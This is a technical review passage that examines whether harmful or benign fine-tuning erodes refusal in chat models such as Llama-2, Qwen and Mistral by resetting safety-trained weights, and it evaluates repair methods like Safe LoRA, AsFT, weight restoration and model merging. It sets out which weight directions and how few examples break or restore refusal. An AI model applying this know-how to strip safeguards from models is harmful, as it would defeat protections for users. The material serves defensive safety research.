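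### Cosine and reset coefficient

Let S be a chosen set of weights, a the alignment update on S and f the fine-tuning update on S, each written as a list of numbers. Their cosine similarity, the measure that Li, Yao and colleagues applied to activations, is −1 if fine-tuning moved S straight back along the path of the alignment update and +1 if it moved S further along that path. The cosine does not depend on distance, so a tiny step towards the base values gets the same score as a full return. The reset coefficient does depend on distance:

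r = −(f · a) / ‖a‖²

The reset coefficient r is 0 if fine-tuning undid none of the alignment update on S and 1 if it undid all of it. A negative value means that fine-tuning moved S further from its base values along the alignment update, and a value above 1 means that it moved S past them. The coefficient is related to the cosine by r = −cos × ‖f‖ / ‖a‖. This report uses it to compare studies that report cosines, overlaps or projections, but it is not an established measure.

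Suppose a model has four weights. Safety training raised the first by 0.20, lowered the second by 0.10 and left the others unchanged, so the alignment update a is (0.20, −0.10, 0, 0). S contains the first two weights, and ‖a‖² is 0.05.

| What fine-tuning did | Fine-tuning update | r on S | ‖f‖ / ‖a‖ on S | Cosine over all four weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | (−0.18, 0.09, 0.01, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.00 |
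| Overwrite | (0.05, 0.10, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bypass | (0, 0, 0.30, −0.20) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full reset with large changes elsewhere | (−0.20, 0.10, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −0.16 |

For the reset in the top row, f · a is −0.18 × 0.20 + 0.09 × −0.10 = −0.045, and dividing by −0.05 gives a reset coefficient of 0.9. The overwrite and the bypass both have a coefficient of 0. They differ in the size of the fine-tuning update on S, which is half that of the alignment update for the overwrite and zero for the bypass.

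In the bottom row, both safety-critical weights are back at their base values, but the cosine over all four weights is only −0.16 because most of the fine-tuning update's length comes from the other two. In real models, safety training also changes weights outside S. The reset coefficient of a whole model is the average over its parts, weighted by each part's share of ‖a‖². If S holds 1% of that total and returns fully to base, the other weights need to move only about 1% further along the alignment update to bring the whole-model cosine to zero. A near-zero cosine over a whole model therefore does not rule out a reset in a small set of weights.

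Distance from the base model is a poor substitute for r because it also depends on movement perpendicular to a. If e is the part of f perpendicular to a, the squared distance of S from its base values after fine-tuning is (1 − r)²‖a‖² + ‖e‖². Weights that have moved halfway back (r = 0.5) but have also moved perpendicular to a by a distance of ‖a‖ end up 12% further from their base values than they were before fine-tuning.

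### A near-zero cosine in Llama-2

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, compared the alignment and fine-tuning updates in Llama-2-7B. They calculated the alignment update as a true WA − W0, subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. For the fine-tuning updates, they fine-tuned the chat model on 10 to 500 purely harmful examples from each of four datasets and subtracted the chat model's weights from the fine-tuned weights.

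The cosine between the harmful updates and the alignment update averaged 0.0006. It showed no trend with the number of examples, and the averages for the six training sizes all lay between 0.00057 and 0.00073. With the subtractions done in this order, a reset would produce a negative cosine, but all the reported values are positive. If the signs are meaningful, harmful fine-tuning moved Llama-2 slightly further from its base model, but by a negligible amount. Even if the fine-tuning update were as long as the alignment update, r for the whole model would be −0.0006. This is good evidence against the idea that harmful fine-tuning moves the whole model back toward its base model.

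The baseline is harder to accept because it is higher than random directions should give. Yang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.0085 between the alignment update and random directions, more than ten times the figure for harmful updates, and take this gap as a sign that the alignment update contains real safety-related structure. In a matrix of 16.8 million entries, the cosine with a random direction is typically about 0.0002 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. The reported baseline is always positive and averages between 0.00848 and 0.00849 at every training size.

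Signed cosines with random directions centred on zero can't produce those values. Random numbers with a non-zero average might, and so might averaging absolute cosines over separate rows or columns. The average absolute cosine between random lists of about 9,000 numbers is 0.0085, and the rows and columns of Llama-2-7B's main matrices have 4,096 or 11,008 entries. Averaging absolute values would also hide whether an update moves towards the base model or away from it. However, it would be unlikely to give a figure as low as 0.0006 for the harmful updates, so the two figures may come from different calculations. The gap between them is therefore weak evidence of anything, though the cosine for harmful updates is close to zero whichever calculation produced it.

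### What a rank-8 update can undo

The paper's standard set-up is LoRA of rank 8 on the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices in each layer. Under that set-up, r is exactly 0 on all other matrices, including those in the MLPs.

How far a low-rank update can return an adapted matrix to its base values depends on how widely the alignment update spreads over different directions. Yang and colleagues measure this spread by effective rank, the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest one. The alignment update's effective rank averages about 700, out of a maximum of around 4,096. In a square matrix of that size with an effective rank of 700, the eight strongest directions account for at most about 6% of the update's squared length. A rank-8 update that returned those eight directions exactly to base would therefore bring r to at most about 0.06 for the whole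 matrix, and r could go higher only if the update overshot the base values.

A low-rank update can reset a small set of weights more easily than a large one. A rank-8 update to the same matrix could return any eight complete rows to their base values. It has about 65,000 free parameters, so it could return at most about that many scattered entries, or 0.4% of the matrix. Pruning suggests a scattered set of 3%, which is about 500,000 entries. Rank-8 LoRA couldn't normally return all of them exactly, but it could still move many of them part of the way.

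This limit may not have applied to the harmful updates behind the near-zero cosine. Their effective rank averaged 179, but a rank-8 matrix has only eight non-zero singular values, so its effective rank can't exceed 8. The updates may have come from full fine-tuning, which would make the near-zero cosine more informative because full fine-tuning could have reset the weights completely. Alternatively, merging a LoRA update into weights stored at low precision could have added rounding errors in many directions. Such errors lengthen the update and pull its cosine towards zero, which would make the result less informative.

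### The premise of Safe LoRA

Some defences treat the alignment update as a safe direction. Safe LoRA compares each layer's LoRA update with its projection onto the alignment update and, where the two differ too much, replaces the update with the projection. It assumes that weight changes along the alignment update preserve safety and that other changes endanger it.

That is plausible for movement away from the base model. But movement back toward the base model lies on the same line and leads to a model that was never trained to refuse. In the small transformer of Jain and colleagues, refusal weakened along this path. Projecting an update onto the alignment update keeps movement in both directions. In the four-weight example, it removes the changes of 1 and −1 from the bottom row's update and leaves (−0.20, 0.10, 0, 0), which is a full reset. This kind of defence should work against many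 overwrites and bypasses but fail against a reset.

Safe LoRA partly works as a defence. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. When the rest were news classification, 17.6% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.6% with Safe LoRA. When the rest were GSM8K maths problems, the figures were 56.0% and 36.0%. If a return to base-model values had caused most of the damage, Safe LoRA's projection should have preserved it. But projection also makes the update smaller, which was enough to restore some refusals in Lee and colleagues' filter experiment.

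AsFT, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, applies the same premise during training. It adds a penalty to the loss for the part of each update that lies outside the alignment update's directions:

loss = task loss + λ ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the fine-tuning update, C⊥ is meant to remove whatever lies along the alignment update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, harmful answers fell to 4.0% with the news data and 14.4% with GSM8K, and accuracy dropped little or not at all. When the researchers instead penalised movement along the alignment update, harmful answers stayed common at every strength they tried.

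In the reverse experiment, penalising movement towards the base model did not help. This seems to be direct evidence against a reset, but the way AsFT computes its penalty weakens it. If d is the alignment update to a matrix, the exact projection is d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ. When d is square and has full rank, this equals the identity, so no part of the fine-tuning update would lie outside the alignment directions. To save time, Yang and colleagues use ddᵀ/‖d‖ instead, which scales the component along each singular direction of d by the squared singular value divided by ‖d‖. If d is 4,096 by 4,096 with an effective rank of 700, that factor is at most ‖d‖/120. It would reach 1 only if alignment had changed each entry by about 0.03, which is roughly the size of the weights in models of this kind.

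If alignment changed the weights by much less than that, the factor is close to zero in every direction. The AsFT penalty then falls on nearly the whole fine-tuning update, whatever its direction, and a reverse penalty based on the same formula falls on almost nothing. The two experiments would then be comparing a strong restriction on learning with a weak one. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 74.5% on news and from 26.0% to 15.6% on GSM8K, which fits this reading. AsFT may be a useful defence, but its success does not establish which direction of movement caused the harm.

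In a related measurement, Yang and colleagues moved the aligned weights along a straight line and recorded the largest step, in either direction, after which the model still counted as safe. In Llama-2, that step was 0.129 along the alignment update and 0.010 along a harmful update. The measurement also doesn't separate steps toward the base model from steps away from it, so the 0.129 could come entirely from steps away.

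### Shared directions in five models

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the alignment update has any special connection with safety. They used base and aligned versions of five models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful conversations. Both runs used full fine-tuning, so LoRA's rank limit did not apply.

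They took the strongest output directions from each matrix of the alignment update and measured what share of a fine-tuning update's squared length, or "energy", lay along them. The share rose in proportion to the number of directions. It was about the same for the maths and harmful updates, and about the same for randomly chosen directions. If fine-tuning had simply reversed the alignment update, more of the fine-tuning update's energy would have been in the strongest directions, so the result is evidence against a reset of whole matrices. It is only weak evidence about a partial reset, because a cosine of −0.16 would account for only about 2.4% of an update's energy, and the other 97.6% could easily mask it.

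Ponkshe and colleagues next kept only the part of each update that lay along the chosen directions and tested the resulting models. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows the harmful fine-tune's average scores with half of the directions kept, which retains about half of the energy.

| Model | Base | Aligned | Strongest half of alignment directions | Random half of alignment directions | Whole harmful update |
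|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.27 | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 4.13 | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 3.27 | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 2.53 | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.90 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 2.12 |

In all five models, the strongest half of the directions did more damage than a random half with about the same energy. In the maths update, the strongest half also produced slightly higher maths accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

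However, in Llama-2 the strongest half had a larger advantage over a random half for harmfulness than for maths. It accounted for 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half, and for 60% of the gain in maths accuracy, compared with 50%. Its advantage was also larger for harm in three of the other four models, though this comparison is rough because accuracies were rounded to the nearest percentage point. The alignment directions may therefore be connected with refusal in some way beyond their general influence.

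This result is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' filter experiment, in which the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions did less damage than a uniformly scaled-down update of the same size. They used LoRA on a different model and did not compare the filtered part with random directions. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then deleted the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions. Maths ability and harmfulness fell together. Deleting these directions reduced maths ability more than deleting random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Projection therefore failed to separate the useful part of the update from the harmful part. This conflicts with the results for Safe LoRA, which cut harmful answers on the news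 data from 17.6% to 5.6% while accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 81.2%. Sorting news articles into four categories probably requires much less change to the weights than learning maths does, so the same projection may reduce accuracy less on the news task.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the strongest directions of the three updates in pairs. Their overlap score is 0 if two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and alignment updates were not the pair with the highest overlap in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the harmful and maths updates overlapped most. To separate safety from instruction-following, the researchers repeated the test with models they had trained from the base weights on safe answers alone. In that test, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update.

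If harmful fine-tuning mainly reversed the alignment update, we would expect those two updates to be the most similar pair. They might not be even then, because the harmful and maths updates start from the same weights and use the same training procedure, while the alignment update starts from the base model and, in most cases, comes from a company's much longer training run. The shared starting point could make the harmful and maths updates similar regardless of how refusal changed.

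The overlap score also can't distinguish a reset from an overwrite, because reversing an update's sign doesn't change its directions. Suppose the alignment update makes a matrix add an output u for an input v. Fine-tuning that subtracts u for the input v is a full reset, with r = 1. Fine-tuning that adds u for a perpendicular input w is an overwrite, with r = 0. The overlap of output directions is 1 in both cases. The energy measure has the same limitation.

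Rounding may have affected these results too. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and trained at a peak learning rate of 0.00001. If the weights stayed in that format during training, a step of that size would leave any weight with a magnitude above about 0.004 unchanged. The updates would then depend partly on which weights were small enough to change, which could make the updates' energy look more evenly spread.

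Qwen-2.5 7B scored 2.12 after harmful fine-tuning, above the base model's 1.90. Returning every weight to its base value would have given 1.90, so the scores alone show that fine-tuning did not do this in Qwen-2.5 7B.

### Drift in a dangerous direction

A before-and-after comparison can miss movement that later training reverses. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B throughout LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions. They projected the accumulated change onto three reference directions, each from the starting model to a further-trained version of it. They obtained two "danger" directions by training on unsafe examples from two datasets, and a "safety" direction by DPO on safety preferences. To check the directions, they moved the starting weights along each one, and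 safety fell or rose as expected.

Fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless dataset, moved the model towards the same region of weight space as training on harmful data. The projection onto both danger directions rose throughout training, while the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. The danger projection first climbed quickly from 0 to about 6, while the safety score (from a reward model) fell only from about 5 to 4. The danger projection then rose more slowly, but the safety score dropped below 1.

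None of this shows movement towards the pretrained model, W0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use "base model" to mean the aligned model they start from, WA, and they define the danger directions without W0. Those directions could still point towards W0, and the cosine between a danger direction and W0 − WA would show whether they do. If the near-zero cosine from Llama-2 also holds in Qwen3, the danger directions are almost perpendicular to W0 − WA, and drift along them does not return the whole model to W0.

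The flat safety projection has a similar limitation. The safety direction describes what extra safety training would add, which may differ from what the original training added. If the two are similar, a reset should have made the projection negative, so the flat projection is mild evidence against a reset.

Part of the drift towards danger may also come from supervised training itself, whatever the content. The runs on Dolly and on unsafe data both used supervised training on example answers, whereas the safety direction came from DPO. Any effect of supervised training that doesn't depend on content, such as a change in the length or style of answers, would appear in the danger projection. Adding a reference direction from supervised training on other harmless data, ideally data that leaves refusal intact, would show how much of the drift is specific to harm.

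Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the same directions to score individual training examples. They justify the score with an approximation that can also be turned into a test for resets. For one step of plain gradient descent on an example z, at learning rate η,

η [L(z, start) − L(z, target)] ≈ (step) · (target − start)

where L is the loss on the example. With WA as the start and W0 as the target, dividing both sides by ‖a‖² gives the reset coefficient of that first step:

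r ≈ η [L(z, WA) − L(z, W0)] / ‖a‖²

The first step therefore moves towards the base model if the base model assigns the example answer a higher probability than the aligned model does. This is likely for answers that comply with harmful requests, which safety training made less probable, but less likely for answers to ordinary instructions in a chat format, which the aligned model should predict better. The approximation assumes the loss is linear between WA and W0, and optimisers such as AdamW don't follow the plain gradient, so it can suggest whether the weights move towards the base model but not reliably how far. It also works for a smaller set of weights S if W0 is replaced by the aligned model with only S reset to its base values.

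The 2026 paper *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* describes a pull back towards an earlier training state, but measures it in activations, not weights.

### The measurement that is still missing

Yang et al., Ponkshe et al., and Wang, Zhang et al. report neither a reset coefficient nor a distance from W0 for weights identified as safety-critical. The pruning and freezing studies identify such weights but don't report whether fine-tuning moves them toward or away from their base-model values. Combining the two kinds of study would show more directly than either does alone whether fine-tuning returns them there.

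The experiment needs a model family with public base, SFT and aligned weights. With the SFT weights, the experimenter can compute r separately for the later training stage, which may contain more of the safety training and less of the instruction training. Before any fine-tuning, the experimenter would choose S in several ways, because the selection depends heavily on the method and the prompts. Candidates include the top weights by ESI, the pruning set difference, weights ranked by the effect of returning them to base, and layers 13 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal failed or recovered in Lee and colleagues' hybrids.

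Single weights may be the wrong unit for this comparison. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety information is spread over many of a matrix's entries. They rotate each matrix into coordinates based on activations from harmful prompts and refusals, then freeze the most safety-sensitive coordinates. In a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the average attack score after ordinary fine-tuning was 53.8. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0, freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4, and freezing only 10% of the rotated coordinates reduced it to 14.7. The rotation doesn't change r for a whole matrix, but it changes which sets can be chosen as S, so a reset spread over thousands of entries might be concentrated in a few rotated coordinates.

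The experimenter would first check that returning S to its base values in the aligned model reduces refusal, since otherwise r on S has little bearing on refusal. They would then fine-tune the aligned model on several different amounts of harmful data and of ordinary data, save the weights often enough to catch when refusal fails, and compute r and the perpendicular part e for each save.

The value of r needs several comparisons before it means anything:

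- Random sets should contain the same number of weights from each matrix, with alignment changes of similar size. If they return towards base just as much, the movement is not specific to safety-critical weights.
- Shuffling the alignment update within each matrix and recomputing r shows how large a value can arise by chance.
- Fine-tunes that leave refusal intact, such as the maths-trained Qwen3-4B that gave fewer harmful answers after training, should have a lower r on S if a reset is what destroys refusal.

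Storing all weights at full precision also matters, because a short fine-tune can change a weight by less than the rounding error of a 16-bit format.

Even a high r would only show that the weights moved back, not that this caused the loss of refusal. To test the cause, the experimenter would remove one part of the fine-tuning update at a time and count refusals again. If a single mechanism were responsible, the results should look like this:

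| Change to the fine-tuned model | After a reset | After an overwrite | After a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the movement towards base on S (add ra) | Refusal returns | Little change | Little change |
| Cancel the sideways movement on S (subtract e) | Little change | Refusal returns | Little change |
| Cancel the update outside S | Little change | Little change | Refusal returns |

Each experiment that removes part of the fine-tuning update needs a control that removes an equally large random part. If refusal returns only when the experimenter removes two of the chosen parts together, fine-tuning has combined mechanisms. If removing any one of them is enough to restore refusal, the damage was probably only just sufficient to break it, and a run with more training examples would be a better test.

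## Restoration experiments: putting weights back to their aligned values

In a restoration experiment, researchers take a fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals and reset some of its weights to their values in the aligned model. If refusal returns, its loss depended on the changes that fine-tuning made to those weights. But the experiment can't show whether the weights had moved towards their base-model values, because resetting a weight undoes its change in either direction.

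When training could change all three weights in the toy model, it ended near p = 0.44, q = 1.44 and r = 3.20, with an output of about 6, compared with 3 for the aligned model. Restoring either p or q alone lowers the output to 4.6, even though p had moved towards its base value and q had moved away from its own.

A successful repair also does not show that the restored weights are safety-critical. In the toy bypass, fine-tuning doubles r and leaves p and q unchanged. Restoring r repairs the model completely, although r is not safety-critical. To rule out a bypass, researchers would have to choose the weights by a separate test, such as pruning the aligned model, before looking at what fine-tuning changed.

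The size of the changes is a poor guide to which weights to restore. Lee and colleagues, who had restored refusal by deleting the two largest directions of each matrix's update, also measured how the update was distributed across layers. In all four models they plotted, increasing the number of harmful examples from 50 to 100 moved the bulk of the update to higher layers, but the average layer at which refusal recovered stayed the same.

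### Choosing weights by the harmful direction

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of restoration experiments in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They give 256 harmful prompts to the aligned model and the fine-tuned model, and record the vector at the last token of each prompt after a layer two thirds of the way through the network. They call the average of each model's vectors that model's harmful direction.

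This direction is an average over harmful prompts, not a difference between harmful and ordinary prompts, so it includes much that all prompts share. In the five aligned models studied, its cosine with the same average for ordinary prompts ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. Fine-tuning changed the harmful direction substantially, and the cosine between the directions before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.40 to 0.82.

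The method then looks for weights whose restoration would bring the two harmful directions back together. Its loss is

loss = −cos(d_A, d_F)

where d_A and d_F are the harmful directions of the aligned and fine-tuned models. If g is the gradient of this loss with respect to a weight, the weight qualifies for restoration when

g × (w_F − w_A) > 0

A weight qualifies for restoration if a step of gradient descent would move it towards its aligned value. Suppose a weight was 0.30 in the aligned model and is 0.35 after fine-tuning. If the gradient g is positive, lowering the weight reduces the loss, so the weight qualifies. If g is negative, the weight stays at 0.35. The rule does not use the base-model value, which could be 0.40 or 0.20.

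The method selects the 0.2% of weights with the largest gradients among those that qualify and resets them to their aligned values. It then recomputes the harmful direction and repeats, for up to 20 rounds. Yang, Tao and colleagues don't state the total share restored, but 20 rounds of 0.2% can restore at most 4% of the weights. Only layers up to the one where they measure the direction can change, so the last third of the network keeps its fine-tuned values.

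The restoration procedure checks task performance after five rounds to protect what the user wanted the model to learn. If performance has dropped by 5% or more, the procedure starts again with an extra step that returns a fifth of the weights restored in each round to their fine-tuned values. This was necessary in only nine of the 125 test cases.

### Results on 125 fine-tuned models

Yang, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They used rank-8 LoRA to train each model on five tasks, such as writing database queries and summarising dialogues, and mixed in 0 to 1,500 harmful examples. On average, restoration cut the share of harmful questions the models answered from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.9%.

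In a smaller test, restoring even fewer weights (0.1% per round and at most 2% in total) reduced the share of harmful answers from 51–64% to 0.7–7.0%. The choice of prompts for measuring the harmful direction made little difference, and 16 prompts worked about as well as 256.

They also fine-tuned the five models on 100 harmful examples and nothing else. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that each model answered harmfully.

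| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.7% | 64.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 63.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 11.5% | 71.5% | 1.8% |

Restoring every weight in the Mistral model would return it to its original 35.5%, but restoring only a few lowered the figure to 1.8%. The partial restoration must therefore have done something besides undo the effects of fine-tuning.

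Selective restoration can overshoot because it reverses only the changes that work against its target. Suppose fine-tuning changes three weights, and the changes shift a model's tendency to refuse by −5, −4 and +3. Restoring the first two weights leaves the +3 in place, so the model is more inclined to refuse than it was before fine-tuning. In all five models, the average vector for ordinary prompts ended up closer to the aligned model's harmful direction than it was originally, which suggests a similar overshoot. Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute the extra refusals of harmful requests to this shift, but it could also make the models refuse harmless requests, which their tests did not cover.

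Overshooting weakens the inference that the restored weights are where refusal was lost. A tenth of a percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is still seven million weights, and a procedure that can choose freely among that many changes may be able to increase refusal by combining changes that had little to do with the original loss.

Yang, Tao and colleagues did not restore an equal number of random weights for comparison, so their results are weak evidence that the damage lies in the particular weights they restored. A random set would probably have done little, since by a linear estimate, restoring a random 4% of the weights removes only about 4% of the update's effect. A more informative comparison would apply the same gradient-guided selection to weights that pruning ranks as unimportant for safety. If restoring those weights also brought refusal back, the success would be due to the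 selection procedure rather than the location of the damage.

Refusal came back even though the last third of the network kept its fine-tuned weights, so the changes there were not enough to suppress it, at least against the possibly stronger signal from the repaired layers. Measuring the harmful direction at later layers, which also lets more layers change, worked better up to about two-thirds of the way through the network and helped little beyond that. This fits Lee and colleagues' recovery layers, which lay between just under 50% and 80% of the way through.

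### A comparison with random weights

*NLSR* (Neuron-Level Safety Realignment), by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, includes the missing comparison, though in a different kind of experiment. They aligned the pretrained Llama-3-8B themselves with a rank-128 LoRA, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a task, 5% of them harmful. Their "neurons" are single entries of the two small matrices that make up each LoRA update.

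They score these entries much as Wei and colleagues scored ranks, by finding the output directions that matter most for safe answers. They select the top 20%, compare the selected entries in each layer with those of a safer reference model, and replace them mainly in the layers that differ most. The table shows the results for a model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Entries replaced | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
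|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| Random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Top entries by Wanda | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| Top entries by SNIP | 30.1% | 96.0% |
| Top entries by their own score | 20.4% | 96.2% |

The choice of entries clearly matters if the random set was the same size, which the design implies but the paper doesn't state. Random replacement still achieved 29% of the best method's reduction. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety-related entries that fell into the random set by chance. That is plausible, since a random fifth of the entries should contain about a fifth of the important ones.

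However, the replacement values in this table are not the aligned ones. The reference model is an exaggerated version of the aligned model:

W_ref = W_A + 0.9 × (W_A − W_SFT)

where W_SFT is a less safe version that had only supervised training. The replacements therefore push the model beyond its aligned state. In tests on two other tasks, Yi and colleagues also used plain aligned values. Harmful answers then fell from 55.7% to 44.4% after training on news classification and from 53.2% to 41.5% after training on GSM8K. With the exaggerated values, they fell to 29.9% and 25.1%.

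Restoring the selected entries to their actual aligned values thus reduced the rate of harmful answers by only 11 or 12 percentage points. In the film-review test, replacing randomly chosen entries with exaggerated values reduced it by about as much. The tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But no control restored randomly chosen entries to their plain aligned values, and that comparison is needed to locate the damage.

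Replacing entries of a LoRA matrix is also much less precise than replacing individual weights. The update is the product of two matrices, so changing one entry changes a whole row or column of the update. Replacing a fifth of the entries alters practically every weight in the full matrix, so the experiment can't narrow the damage down to a fifth of the model's weights.

*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) contains a better-controlled comparison, although in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The experiment keeps the fine-tuning changes on a chosen subset of weights and returns the rest to their pretrained values. In five settings, the chosen subsets preserved 48% to 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while random subsets with the same number of weights in each layer preserved 26% to 61%.

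Randomly chosen weights can evidently retain much of the effect of fine-tuning. In a chat model, a selective repair that restored refusal would therefore mean little if a random one did nearly as well. Matching the number of weights isn't quite enough, because the subsets in the CLIP study still differed in how much their weights had changed. Restoring weights that changed more can have a larger effect, even if they have no special connection with refusal.

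### Restoring whole models and whole layers

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, move every weight part of the way back:

W_merged = (1 − λ)W_A + λW_F

Moving every weight back toward its aligned value by the same proportion is the same as multiplying the fine-tuning update by λ. Values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 were tried, and the one with the best task performance on validation data was kept, without using safety to choose. Because the scaling is uniform, the experiment can't show which weight changes damaged safety. It is useful as a baseline because it shows how much refusal returns when the whole update is made smaller.

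*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only some of the LoRA-adapted matrices. It first trains a separate safety model on safe answers to harmful prompts. It then uses Safe LoRA's comparison with the alignment update to flag matrices that seem to have lost safety. In each flagged matrix, it replaces the fine-tuning update with a weighted average of that update and the safety model's.

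The table shows harmful answers on HEx-PHI before and after each repair. Task scores are accuracies, except for the medical advice task, which is scored by similarity to reference answers.

| Repair | Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Task score, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farn and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, medical advice | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.571, 0.574 |
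| Farn and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8%, 69.2% |
| Farn and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 65.9%, 67.0% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 2.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% | 27.4%, 27.0% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 2.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 72.6%, 72.2% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 11.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% | 70.1%, 72.9% |
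| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 11.5% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 79.6%, 80.3% |

Shrinking the whole fine-tuning update recovered most of the lost refusals in the worst-affected model, Llama-3-8B trained on medical advice, without any loss on the task. So refusals can be recovered without identifying the weights responsible for their loss. Restoring a particular set of weights is evidence that those weights are responsible only if it works better than shrinking the whole update by a comparable amount.

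Farn and colleagues also tried DARE, which sets a random share of the weight changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate before merging. In the medical case, 23.4% of answers were still harmful after DARE, compared with 4.1% after plain merging. Random restoration may not explain this gap, because a third method that drops no changes left 24.3%. The gap could instead come from the value of λ that each method ended up with.

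The SafeMERGE results look more selective, because harmful answers fell noticeably when Djuhera and colleagues merged only eight of the roughly 60 adapted matrices. But they did not compare this with merging eight random matrices, and merging did not return the matrices to their aligned values. Both repaired Qwen-2 models gave fewer harmful answers than the aligned model, so at least part of the benefit must come from the safety model's new safety training.

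Like Safe LoRA's projection, their test for flagging matrices ignores the sign of an update, so it can't distinguish a matrix that has returned exactly to its base-model values from one that has moved equally far in the opposite direction.

### Recovery after ten safety examples

Researchers can also restore refusal by training instead of copying weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until neither gave harmful answers on HEx-PHI. It then fine-tuned all their weights on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A hundred Alpaca examples were enough to make most of Llama's answers harmful.

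Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero in both model families. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The study also tested starting Llama's answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", a method that changes no weights.

| Llama's extra safety training | After 100 Alpaca examples | With a refusal phrase added | After ten safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
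| 256 examples | 85.7% | 34.9% | 0% |
| About 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

*When Safety Routing Breaks* concludes that a model retains its safety information after benign fine-tuning. On this account, the model still detects that a request is harmful, but the last steps of its computation no longer turn that information into a refusal.

The recovery probably did not work by putting the weights back. It seems to have added a small new change that outweighed the damage. The listed settings imply about ten update steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 for the recovery, which used ten safety examples, and 25 steps at 0.00005 for the Alpaca training. If both runs used AdamW, the recovery could move a weight by at most about 0.0001 and the Alpaca training by up to about 0.00125, so any weight that the Alpaca training had moved most of that distance stayed far from its aligned value.

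### Erased, or quick to relearn?

Recovery may also be fast because refusal is easy to learn. Ten examples might teach even a model with no safety training to refuse. Lee and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones almost as well as aligned models do, so even a completely reset model would only have to learn to act on that information.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* lacks the obvious control of training the base model on the same ten examples. If the base model needed many more examples to reach the same refusal rate, something from the earlier safety training must have survived in the damaged model. The paper also doesn't test whether the recovered models refuse harmless requests. A model that had learned from the ten refusals to refuse everything would also have an attack success rate of zero. The paper reports mostly stable scores on three question-answering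 tests, but these tests normally compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they could miss a habit of refusing in conversation.

The evidence from the refusal phrase has a similar weakness. A base model's training data includes plenty of text in which an apology comes before a refusal, so the model might also continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal.

The table's two rows compare versions of Llama that received the same Alpaca training and the same phrase. The phrase removed 96% of harmful answers in the version with more safety training and 59% in the other. If the Alpaca training had erased the extra safety training, the two versions should have responded about equally. Some of the extra safety training apparently survived, which is evidence against a complete reset but not a partial one.

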